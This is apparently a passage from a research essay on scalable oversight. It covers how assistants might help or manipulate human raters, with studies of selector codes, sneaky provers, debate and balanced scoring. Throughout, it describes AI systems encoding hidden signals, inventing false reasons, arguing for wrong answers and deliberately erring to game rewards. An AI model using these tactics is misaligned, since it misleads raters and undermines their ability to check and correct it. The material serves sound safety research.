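Research on explaining classifications has studied this kind of signalling in detail. In cooperative rationalisation, a *selector* network picks out a few words or pixels, and a *predictor* network classifies the item from these alone. Developers train both networks to make the predictor as accurate as possible. They hope the selector will pick the real evidence, but its choice can instead be a code for the label, as in the earlier example of the comma and the full stop. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes an even simpler code, in which the selector shows the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other.

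The same paper tests what happens when the selector has a probable answer before it chooses. The task was to decide, from 10% of a review's words, whether the review praised a beer's appearance. In one version, a separate classifier first read the whole review and passed its predicted label to the selector.

| Selector | Predictor's accuracy | Share of selected words that people had also marked |
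|---|---|---|
| Without the predicted label | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| With the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| With the predicted label and an opponent | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the selector the label raised the predictor's accuracy by 5 points, almost to the 87.6% it could reach from the full text, but made the selected evidence much worse by human standards. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen the version with the worst evidence.

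The opponent in the last row tries to classify the review from the words that the selector *left out*. Let *L*(in) be the predictor's error on the selected words and *L*(out) the opponent's error on the rest. The selector pays a penalty proportional to

max{*L*(in) − *L*(out) + *h*, 0},

which is zero only when the leftover words are less informative than the selected ones by a margin *h*. A selector that shows only a comma leaves all the real evidence to the opponent and pays for it. This repair could suit an assistant that chooses quotations from a long document, because one can remove the quotations and see what remains. It has no obvious counterpart for an assistant that writes its own arguments.

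Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case with images of handwritten digits. The selector could show the predictor only one of an image's 784 pixels, yet the predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The selector had classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to an independent evaluator, which they had trained on random selections so that it never learned the code. The evaluator was correct 11.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

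Training tends towards such codes because they are optimal. The selector and predictor jointly maximise

E[log *p*(*y* | selected features) − λ·*R*],

where *p* is the predictor's probability for the true label *y*, and *R* grows with the number of features shown. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as possible labels, the best solution never shows more than one feature. Honest evidence usually takes more than one pixel, so it loses to the code.

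Their fix is to train the predictor separately on random selections, so that it can't learn the selector's code. On the digits, this version was 93.8% accurate with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent evaluator. They also tested chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. With evidence from each of three jointly trained selectors, the independent evaluator was only 52% to 54% accurate. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. The separately trained method had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 to 3.57 for the others.

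The B-convince critic couldn't have developed a new code with its judge in this way, because the judge was frozen. The critic could only exploit reactions the judge already had. Human raters who see their own scores over thousands of items, by contrast, may learn that the assistant mentions "edge cases" mainly when the program is flawed. A developer could test for such a code by giving the assistant's messages to raters who have never worked with it. The test would fail if these raters first practised on the same assistant's messages, because they would then learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to evaluators trained on a selector's choices.

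New raters would expose a private code but not deference, which needs no code.

### Teachers penalised for unexplained leaps

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a teacher model that is given a problem and its solution, like an assistant that has the recorded answer. The teacher writes an explanation connecting the two. A student model is then given the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the probability the student assigns to the true solution. The explanations are meant to teach other models to reason.

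Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of the solution, the researchers calculate log *p*, the logarithm of the student's probability for that token given the problem, the explanation and the solution so far. The first part of the reward is

*r*(SS) = average of log *p* + α · (lowest log *p*).

The lowest value matters because a long solution could otherwise hide one token that the student still finds baffling.

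Cetin and colleagues point out that this part alone can't distinguish an explanation that guides the student from one that merely makes the solution more likely. In the extreme case, the teacher could just repeat the solution. They therefore subtract a second part, which concerns the explanation itself. At each token, they compare the predictions of the teacher, who has seen the solution, with those of the student, who has seen only the problem and the explanation up to that point. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two predictions agree. Then

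*r*(KL) = average KL + α · (highest KL), and

*r* = *r*(SS) − λ·*r*(KL).

Suppose a teacher model assigns probability 1 to "4" as the next token because it was given the answer. If the student model gives "4" a probability of 2%, the divergence is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If the earlier steps have raised the student's probability to 50%, the divergence is only about 0.7. Asserting the answer without support is therefore penalized much more than a step the student could nearly have taken alone. In a 100-token explanation, a single divergence of 3.9 adds only 0.039 to the average, so the formula also includes the highest divergence at any token.

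The researchers trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and programming problems and had it write explanations for the same problems. They then trained new students on these explanations and tested the students on three sets of mathematics and science questions. The comparison students had learned from much larger models' reasoning, which had been edited.

| Student and number of training problems | Average score, comparison material | Average score, trained teacher |
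|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

Some of these differences are small, but the students had to solve new problems without a teacher, so they can't have learned only to accept what the teacher told them. This is better evidence of real help than B-convince or the tutoring experiment provides, although good test scores don't prove that every step in the explanations was sound.

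A developer couldn't calculate this penalty directly for human raters, because people don't produce a probability for each token they read. The developer would have to use a model, either as the rater or as a stand-in for a human rater.

The penalty also measures surprise rather than error. In the code-review example, a rater may not be surprised to read that a sorting function fails on negative numbers, so the penalty for that false story could be very small. The penalty for the list [5, 5, 3] could be larger, because a rater who hasn't thought of duplicates wouldn't expect it. Rater assistance is valuable largely because it raises points the rater wouldn't have thought of, and a strong penalty on surprise would discourage some of them.

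## Whether manipulation toward the truth does harm

A rater who believes the false story about negative numbers still enters the correct verdict, "flawed", so it isn't obvious that the developer should mind.

### The case for not minding

The reward model in RLHF is trained on labels without any record of how raters reached them, so a correct label trains it equally well whether it came from a bluff or a test case. If the developer needs only labels, only their accuracy matters.

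People also learn most of what they know from others, and are usually right to. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith hope that people can depend on AI models as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even when they can't easily verify the information. For this, the source has to be reliable, and people's trust has to respond to how reliable it is. A rater who has seen the assistant get 95 of 100 scored items right meets both conditions, so when the assistant says "it is flawed", that rater has a good reason to enter "flawed".

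Raters who think for themselves can also do worse. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues were slightly less accurate than they would have been if they had copied those answers. An assistant that convinced them never to overrule it, even by manipulating them, would have given the developer slightly better labels.

### What the rater is for

These arguments treat the rater as a source of labels. But on known-answer tasks, the developer already has the labels and uses the rater's verdict only to score the assistant, so a successful bluff doesn't give anyone a label they lacked. The arguments must therefore be about later tasks with no recorded answers. The assistant will sometimes be wrong on those tasks, and the same bluffs will lead raters to its wrong verdicts too.

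A developer who wants only labels may accept such manipulation, as long as the assistant is more accurate than the raters. But if several people rate each item, making each of them more accurate can make the group less accurate. Seven raters who work independently, and are each right 80% of the time, reach the right majority verdict about 97% of the time. If all seven defer to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each rater improves by 10 points, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes. The loss would usually be smaller in practice, because real raters share some blind spots. With three raters, deferring to the assistant and voting independently are almost equally accurate.

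Shared mistakes also do more damage in training than scattered ones. A reward model can average out errors in different directions, but if every rater repeats the assistant's mistake about duplicates, the reward model learns that mistake as a human preference.

The other reason to employ raters is to check the models independently. On this view, raters are useful because they sometimes disagree with the assistant when it is wrong. The checking rater from the earlier example accepted 92% of right answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones. Suppose the assistant is right on 950 of 1,000 items, and an expert who is always right settles every disagreement.

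| | Deferring rater | Checking rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts before the expert looks | 950 | 904 |
| Disagreements with the assistant | 0 | 106 |
| Assistant's errors among the disagreements | 0 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts after the expert looks | 950 | 980 |

The deferring rater's labels are more accurate, but the checking rater is more useful for finding the assistant's errors. Most of the checking rater's objections are mistaken, yet they direct the expert to 106 items that contain 30 of the assistant's 50 errors. The deferring rater raises no objections, so the expert can't tell which items to check.

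Disagreements can also reveal a change in the assistant. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the checking rater would disagree with it on 34% of items instead of 10.6%, and the developer would notice even without any recorded answers. With the deferring rater, the developer would see no change in the disagreement rate, because that rater would still agree with everything.

The argument from testimony is also weaker when the rater's job is to check the model. An investor may reasonably trust a company's accounts partly because an auditor has checked them, and an auditor who accepts them because the company is usually honest hasn't done that check. Similarly, the public can reasonably rely on what a model says only if someone has tested it without taking the model's word.

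A developer content for raters to defer completely to the assistant could save money by dropping them and using the assistant's verdicts directly. Raters are still useful for labeling if they know things the assistant doesn't, but in that case manipulation also makes the labels less accurate. The rater in the earlier example who answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest was right 79% of the time. If the model became persuasive enough to talk that rater out of the answers they knew, accuracy would fall to the model's own 65%.

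### Methods that work for either side

In 2017, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguished between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as rhetoric or violence, works for whoever is best at using it. Logical debate is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right. People who use rhetoric to spread a true belief may succeed, but so may their opponents, so an onlooker can't learn who was right from seeing who won.

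Suppose an assistant argues for the truth half the time, and someone learns only that it convinced the rater. If its method convinces raters of 80% of true verdicts and 80% of false ones, the verdict it argued for has a 50% chance of being true, just as it did before. If it has to offer test cases, and these convince the rater of 95% of true verdicts and 10% of false ones, the chance rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The agent score difference described earlier is one way to measure how much better a method works for true verdicts than for false ones.

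Training on known-answer tasks hides the difference, because the damage comes only later, when the assistant is mistaken or dishonest. Dishonesty is worse, because a dishonest assistant could be accurate on 99% of items and lie about the few that mattered to it. Its record would make raters more likely to accept the lies.

Few methods of persuasion work exactly as well for false conclusions as for true ones, but a method that works only slightly better for true ones gives raters little protection. Claude showed this in Liu and colleagues' quiz by successfully arguing for wrong answers.

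### Two accounts of manipulation

None of this settles whether the rater has been wronged, or whether "manipulation" is the right word for influence that leads to the truth.

On an *outcome account*, whether influence is manipulative depends on its effect on the person. On one version, influence is manipulative if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse if they were well informed and had time to think. Leading someone to a true verdict therefore can't be manipulation, at least as far as the verdict is concerned. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system.

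A *process account* counts influence as manipulative if it bypasses the person's reasoning, wherever it leads. The two corresponding kinds of harm are *outcome harm*, which comes from what people go on to believe or do, and *process harm*, which comes from the method and can occur even if people end up better off. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that deception always carries a high level of process harm because it circumvents a person's ability to decide rationally. It also treats deception as a warning sign about outcomes, since successful persuasion is more likely to be harmful if it used deception.

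The four messages about the sorting function show where the accounts disagree.

| Message | What the rater ends up believing | How the rater got there |
|---|---|---|
| "It is flawed" | The true verdict | Trust in the assistant |
| "Every experienced reviewer sees the flaw" | The true verdict and an invented consensus | Social pressure |
| "It fails on negative numbers" | The true verdict and a false reason | A false premise |
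| "Try [5, 5, 3]" | The true verdict and the true reason | A check that could have failed |

If an outcome account covers only the verdict, all four are acceptable. If it covers everything the rater believes, the story about negative numbers is unacceptable, because a well-informed rater wouldn't endorse the belief it creates. The practical harm depends on who reads the comment. A developer who keeps only the verdict "flawed" loses nothing on this item. But if the comment also goes to the programmer, they may rewrite how the function handles negative numbers and leave the real bug in place.

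On a process account, the test case is acceptable and the false story is wrong. The appeal to reviewers is harder to judge than it looks. If experienced programmers really had examined the function and found it faulty, their agreement would be evidence, and it would be fair to mention it. The appeal is wrong because the assistant made the reviewers up.

On the process account, whether the bare assertion bypasses a rater's reasoning depends on why the rater accepts it. A rater who has seen the assistant's record and decides to rely on it is reasoning well, unlike one who accepts the same words because they are tired or because the assistant sounds sure. A developer therefore can't tell from the message alone whether it bypassed anyone's reasoning. But in both cases the rater doesn't check the assistant's claim, so even deference that respects the rater's reasoning can be useless for oversight.

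### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many definitions also require an intention. On the trickery account, for example, a manipulator tries to trick someone into making a mistake. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this account fits cases where people use generative AI to defraud others, but is hard to apply when the AI system itself may be the manipulator, because most people think such systems lack intentions. The paper also takes seriously the idea that manipulation could emerge without anyone intending it, and suggests this could be a greater threat than deliberate misuse.

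Rater-accuracy training could produce manipulation that no one intended, for example by teaching the assistant to write "definitely flawed". The assistant need not intend anything, and the developer only wanted accurate raters. On the trickery account there is no manipulator here, but "definitely" affects the raters just as it would if a salesman had chosen it. The useful test for a developer is therefore how a message affects the rater's judgement, because a definition that depends on intention could miss most of the manipulation that the reward teaches.

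### Steering people for their own good

Someone might grant that an assistant bypasses the rater's reasoning and still defend this as being for the best. Philosophers discuss this defence as *epistemic paternalism*. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* describes a common definition, which is interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. The idea goes back to a 1991 paper by Alvin Goldman. His central example is a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury. Jurors may give too much weight to hearsay or to a defendant's past crimes, so they may be more likely to reach the truth without hearing such evidence.

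An assistant can help a rater by withholding information. The one in Emmons and colleagues' example prevented mistakes by showing a short summary instead of the full manual. Few people would object to that, especially if the person could ask for the manual. People disagree about whether interference without consent can be justified more generally. *Epistemic Paternalism Reconsidered* (2020) collects arguments on this question, with cases from medicine and science communication.

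Goldman's example supports much less than what an assistant trained on known answers might do. The judge in the example leaves out evidence but doesn't invent any, and applies rules that don't depend on knowing whether the defendant is guilty. A second judge, who did know, could admit or exclude each piece of evidence according to whether it would lead the jury to the right verdict. The verdicts would be very accurate, but the jury would add nothing to them, and nobody would find out if the judge was wrong. An assistant that has the recorded answer and chooses its words by their effect on the rater's verdict is in the same position as the second judge.

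The "own good" part of the definition also fits poorly. Raters rarely care whether a stranger's function is correct. The developer wants the verdict, so the steering mostly benefits the developer. A developer could at least ask for raters' consent, after telling them that the assistant has learned to bring them to the right answer and may use rhetoric to do it. That would answer the complaint that the developer was managing raters without their knowledge. But it would make them a better check only if the warning led them to check more. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment over-relied on the fact-checker despite being told that it could make mistakes.

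### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition depends on how people are influenced and makes no exception for true conclusions. Under the constitution, Claude may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or making well-reasoned arguments. It may also appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it should never use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

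They define deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. This is closer to an outcome account, and it covers misleading emphasis and technically true statements meant to mislead, as well as lies.

Askell and Carlsmith also offer the rule of thumb that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to discover. Showing the test case easily meets this standard, since an assistant could say "I chose this example because it makes the function fail" without weakening the example. But admitting "I invented the problem with negative numbers because you would believe it" would ruin the message.

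Claude's constitution also says that Claude's visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that actually led to its conclusion. An assistant that was given the recorded answer "flawed", then made up an argument and presented it as the basis for its verdict, would break this norm even if the argument happened to be sound. Saying "definitely flawed" is a milder case. The constitution forbids conveying more confidence than the model has, but an assistant that has seen the answer may well be certain.

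Askell and Carlsmith give a further reason for caution. Because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They worry about excessive dependence and about everyone coming to think alike. A pool of raters who all use one assistant faces the same risks on a smaller scale, and the seven deferring raters are an example of the harm that can result.

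OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, asked models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. The October version adds principles on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). It also keeps a firm expectation of objectivity. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on its guess about what they would like to hear.

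Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The passage says the model should raise overlooked consequences and help the person think, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The passage is about choices, such as whether to send an angry email, so applying it to beliefs about code extends it. If it does apply, it rules out the simplest way to defend manipulation by its outcome, which is to argue that the rater would have agreed in the end.

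Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. If a rater were about to enter "correct" for the flawed function, an assistant following this position would show the rater the list [5, 5, 3] and explain what should happen. If the rater still entered "correct", the assistant would not press further. The rater-accuracy reward would give this assistant 0, but would give 1 to an assistant that switched to flattery and got the verdict changed. A developer with OpenAI's position that trained on this reward alone would be rewarding conduct that its own published norms discourage.

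Both companies also ask their models to support human oversight. Askell and Carlsmith explain that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken views or harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct these flaws. They mainly have in mind people who stop or retrain a model, but the same reasoning applies to the rater as an independent check.

The documents don't show what these companies do when they train assistants for raters. Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution for Anthropic's general-access models and note that some specialised models don't fully fit it. These could include a critic that only the company's own raters see. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

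## Adding an opponent or scoring the assistant's errors

A developer who wants raters to remain a check on the assistant can keep rewarding it for raters' correct verdicts but change how raters reach them. Raters in known-answer training rarely see a misleading message, so they have little reason to become wary. The developer could train an opponent to mislead them, give extra weight to items the assistant gets wrong, or show raters the assistant's evidence without its verdict.

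### Prover–verifier games

In a *prover–verifier game*, a powerful model (the prover) sends a message to a weaker one (the verifier), which then answers a question. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier does well by giving the right answer, and the prover does well whenever the verifier answers "yes", right or wrong. Each minimises its own loss:

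*L*(verifier) = average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

*L*(prover) = average of −log *p*("yes" | *x*, *z*)

Here *p* is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer after seeing the item *x* and the message *z*, and *y* is the right answer. The two models therefore cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can use any information in its messages, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages with no information about the answer. If the verifier commits first, it must allow for a prover that will exploit any weakness. Anil and colleagues proved that this version reaches equilibrium exactly when the verifier's rule is *complete* (some prover can always convince it of a true "yes") and *sound* (no prover can convince it of a false one). The proof assumes such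 a rule exists.

They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the rater-accuracy reward. Each image contained a small plus sign, and the verifier had to classify the image by the colour of the plus. It could see only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. One verifier trained in the game. Another trained with a fully cooperative prover, whose goal was always the right answer. The researchers then froze both verifiers and trained the provers to get a "yes" at any cost. Both verifiers still accepted every true claim. The verifier from the game rejected practically all the false ones, while the verifier with the cooperative partner rejected none. (The tables call this measure precision, but the captions call it specificity, the share of false claims rejected, and only specificity can be zero when a verifier accepts every true claim.)

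Unlike human raters, who start with some suspicion, these networks learned everything from the task. Still, the cooperative verifier was highly accurate in training but had no defence afterwards.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models and school mathematics problems with recorded answers. A single prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The *helpful* prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the *sneaky* prover for incorrect ones. Training runs in rounds:

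1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They train a new verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. They train a new prover against this verifier, in both roles.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start again.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150/400 is 3.25, so they need four gallons and owe $100 each. The only error is the quotient, which is really 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each.

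The sneaky prover makes bare assertion useless because it can make the same assertions. Suppose a rater sees equal numbers of true and false verdicts. A helpful assistant attaches a message *m* to a fraction *h* of the true ones, and a sneaky assistant attaches it to a fraction *s* of the false ones. The chance that a verdict with this message is true is then

*h* / (*h* + *s*).

Both assistants can write "it is flawed" as often as they like, so a rater who believes the claim has a one-half chance of being right. The same is true of the appeal to experienced reviewers and of a private code such as "This function". A failing test case is different, because no test case will make a working function fail. If the rater runs the test, *s* is 0 and a failure shows that the function is flawed. If the rater doesn't run it, the sneaky assistant can invent a failing test case, so the test case is no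 better evidence than the assertion.

This only works if the rater learns. A frozen judge, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' B-convince experiment, would respond to assertions as before, so training would not push the helpful assistant to change. Human raters would have to practise on a mixture of helpful and sneaky messages and find out afterwards which of their verdicts were wrong.

### Style that marks the honest side

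A verifier can also do well in training by recognising who wrote the solution. If helpful solutions use short paragraphs and sneaky ones use long paragraphs, a verifier that looks only at paragraph length will classify most solutions correctly without checking any arithmetic.

Kirchner and colleagues saw this risk when they compared two rewards for the prover. The first gave a fixed penalty for solutions that didn't fit the role, and otherwise rewarded the prover according to the verifier's score. Under this reward, a very small model could tell the helpful and sneaky solutions apart throughout training, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the verifier was learning the two styles instead of correctness.

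The second reward gave −1 to every solution that the verifier scored below the average for that problem, even if the solution fitted the prover's role. A sneaky prover was therefore penalized for unconvincing mistakes and had to imitate the features of honest solutions that the verifier scored highly. By the last round, the small model was barely better than chance at telling which prover had written a solution.

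Balancing the correct and incorrect solutions from each round should also help, because a solution's style then predicts less about whether it is right. Anil and colleagues' stress test, in which a developer freezes the verifier and trains a new prover to fool it, is a further safeguard. A verifier that relies on style will fail this test as soon as the prover copies the style.

### What people made of the solutions

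Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors make 15,983 judgements of solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each. The contractors didn't learn whether they had been right. They became faster and more accurate as they moved from early helpful provers to later ones. The later provers' solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and were more often correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved even more problems, but its solutions were much harder for people to judge.

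This is encouraging because the benefit carried over to people even though the provers had trained only against a small model. The evidence that people found later sneaky solutions harder to catch is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

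The game also does little to discourage bad arguments for true verdicts. As in B-convince, only the final answer counted, so the game rewarded the helpful prover for solutions with a faulty step and a right answer, and trained the verifier to accept such steps.

The verifier's ability also matters. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing budget, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a model verifier near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones.

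An untrained verifier can already resist some deception on material it understands. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 difficult science questions and instructed it to argue for wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that didn't know about the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. This rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Both strategies came from prompts, so a prover trained against Haiku might deceive it more often.

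### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover has to both solve a problem and make the solution easy to check, which lowers its accuracy. They call this loss the *legibility tax*. In their experiments, the prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, and the one trained only for correctness solved about 80%.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, from February 2026, divides the work between a *solver* and two translators. The solver trains only to get the right answer. The *faithful translator* rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and must keep its answer, while the *sneaky translator* sees the true answer and argues for a different one. The paper proves that, when the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and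 the verifier accepts every correct translation and no false proof. This requirement on the verifier is the paper's standard for checkable proofs.

On 1,024 test problems, translating the solver's solutions reduced accuracy only from 57.0% to 56.9%. An ordinary prover–verifier game with the same kind of model reached only 22.3%. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The models were small, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

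Like the translator, an assistant on a known-answer task has a verdict and must explain it. But when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer, and according to the paper's proof, both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. An assistant trained this way would have no incentive to mention that the verdict it was defending looked mistaken.

### Debate and consultancy

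A prover–verifier game shows the rater one message at a time, while a debate shows both sides together. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the rater can question the model.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text. In consultancy, the model argued for the right answer in half the runs and for the wrong answer in the other half.

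| What the judge had | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several versions and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to win. In debates, where an opponent could reply, this made model judges somewhat more accurate because the side with the right answer gained more. It made the judges less accurate when a single consultant argued unopposed, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more.

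In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using only models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but it made little or no difference on mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information.

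A consultant that argues for a falsehood half the time is an easy baseline to beat. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, which is closer to how a developer would use an assistant. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about as likely to be convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. In *open debate*, a second model argues against that answer. Judges then caught many more of the mistakes, but also rejected more of the right answers.

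On the questions about texts, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. A developer choosing the setup with the highest rater accuracy would have removed the opponent, leaving judges much less able to notice mistakes.

These models are now old, and results from newer studies are mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three pairs of models. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right solutions about as often as they did without the critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

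Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after they read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The arguments may not explain all of the rise, since people who start below 50% on two-option questions would improve even if they changed their answers at random. The final scores differ by about 9 points. The five experiments averaged about 100 people each, so this difference could well be due to chance.

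Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The opponent may also learn to mislead the judge. DeepMind's debate training kept its judge fairly reliable, but Kenton and colleagues cite a similar 2026 experiment in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

### Giving right and wrong answers equal weight

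A developer can also leave the assistant without an opponent and change the scoring. Ordinary accuracy gives the correction rate *q*₀ a weight of only 1 − *a*, which is 5% when the assistant is right on 95% of items. *Balanced scoring* gives both rates the same weight:

balanced reward = (*q*₀ + *q*₁)/2.

The checking rater from the earlier example, with *q*₁ = 0.92 and *q*₀ = 0.60, scores 0.76. The deferring rater, with *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₀ = 0, scores 0.50. Any rater whose acceptance of a verdict doesn't depend on whether it is right also scores 0.50, because accepting a fraction *t* of verdicts at random gives *q*₁ = *t* and *q*₀ = 1 − *t*, which average to one half. Khan and colleagues calculated their consultancy scores this way, and Elasky and colleagues' macro-F1 score serves a similar purpose.

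Balanced scoring also changes what a biased appeal earns. If the appeal raises acceptance by δ₁ when the assistant is right and by δ₀ when it is wrong, the reward changes by

(δ₁ − δ₀)/2.

An appeal that works equally well for true and false verdicts now adds nothing to the score, whereas under ordinary accuracy it raises the score whenever the assistant is right more than half the time. The next table applies both scores to results from earlier sections. The accuracy column assumes the raters' rates would stay the same with an assistant that is right on 95% of items.

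| Help given to the rater | Accuracy at *a* = 0.95 | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking: none | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Fact-checking: search results and quotations | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Fact-checking: the same, plus reasoning and verdicts | about 84% | about 65.5% |
| Questions about images: the answer alone | 75.0% | 59.6% |
| Questions about images: the answer with a plain justification | 84.5% | 58.6% |

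In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the reasoning and verdicts score higher than the quotations on accuracy, but lower under balanced scoring. In Cai and colleagues' test of model judges, the justifications score higher than the answer alone on accuracy, but slightly lower under balanced scoring.

Balanced scoring still rewards an appeal that works even slightly better for true verdicts than for false ones. It also doesn't penalise bad arguments for true verdicts, because it scores only the rater's final answer.

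### Where the errors come from

Balanced scoring requires items on which the assistant is wrong, and there are none if it has mastered the training tasks or has the recorded answers. At *a* = 0.95, a batch of 1,000 items has only 50 errors, and these determine half the score. A correction rate of 0.60 measured on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the reward would be much noisier than ordinary accuracy.

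The developer can find real errors by using harder tasks or withholding the recorded answers from the assistant. This gives the assistant a good incentive to provide something raters can check with every verdict, because it can't identify which of its verdicts are wrong and has no other way to help raters catch them.

But the assistant must not control how many errors there are. Suppose it makes 50 honest mistakes in 1,000 items and raters catch 30 of them. It could also give absurd answers to 50 items it would otherwise have got right, and raters would catch all of those. The correction rate would rise from 0.60 to 80/100, or 0.80, and the balanced score from 0.76 to 0.86, even though the assistant had become less accurate. A developer can prevent this by recording the assistant's verdicts before this training starts and scoring only how it presents them.

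*Planted* errors are easier to get in quantity. The developer gives the assistant a false verdict and tells it to argue for it. However, the assistant earns a point when the rater rejects that verdict, so if it recognises the verdict as false, it learns to argue weakly or to include a phrase that raters come to recognise. The correction rate is then high in training but collapses when the assistant makes a sincere mistake and argues for it in earnest.

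The remedy is to reward the assistant for fooling the rater whenever it defends a planted error. The assistant then acts as a sneaky prover, so balanced scoring with planted errors needs much the same setup as a prover–verifier game.

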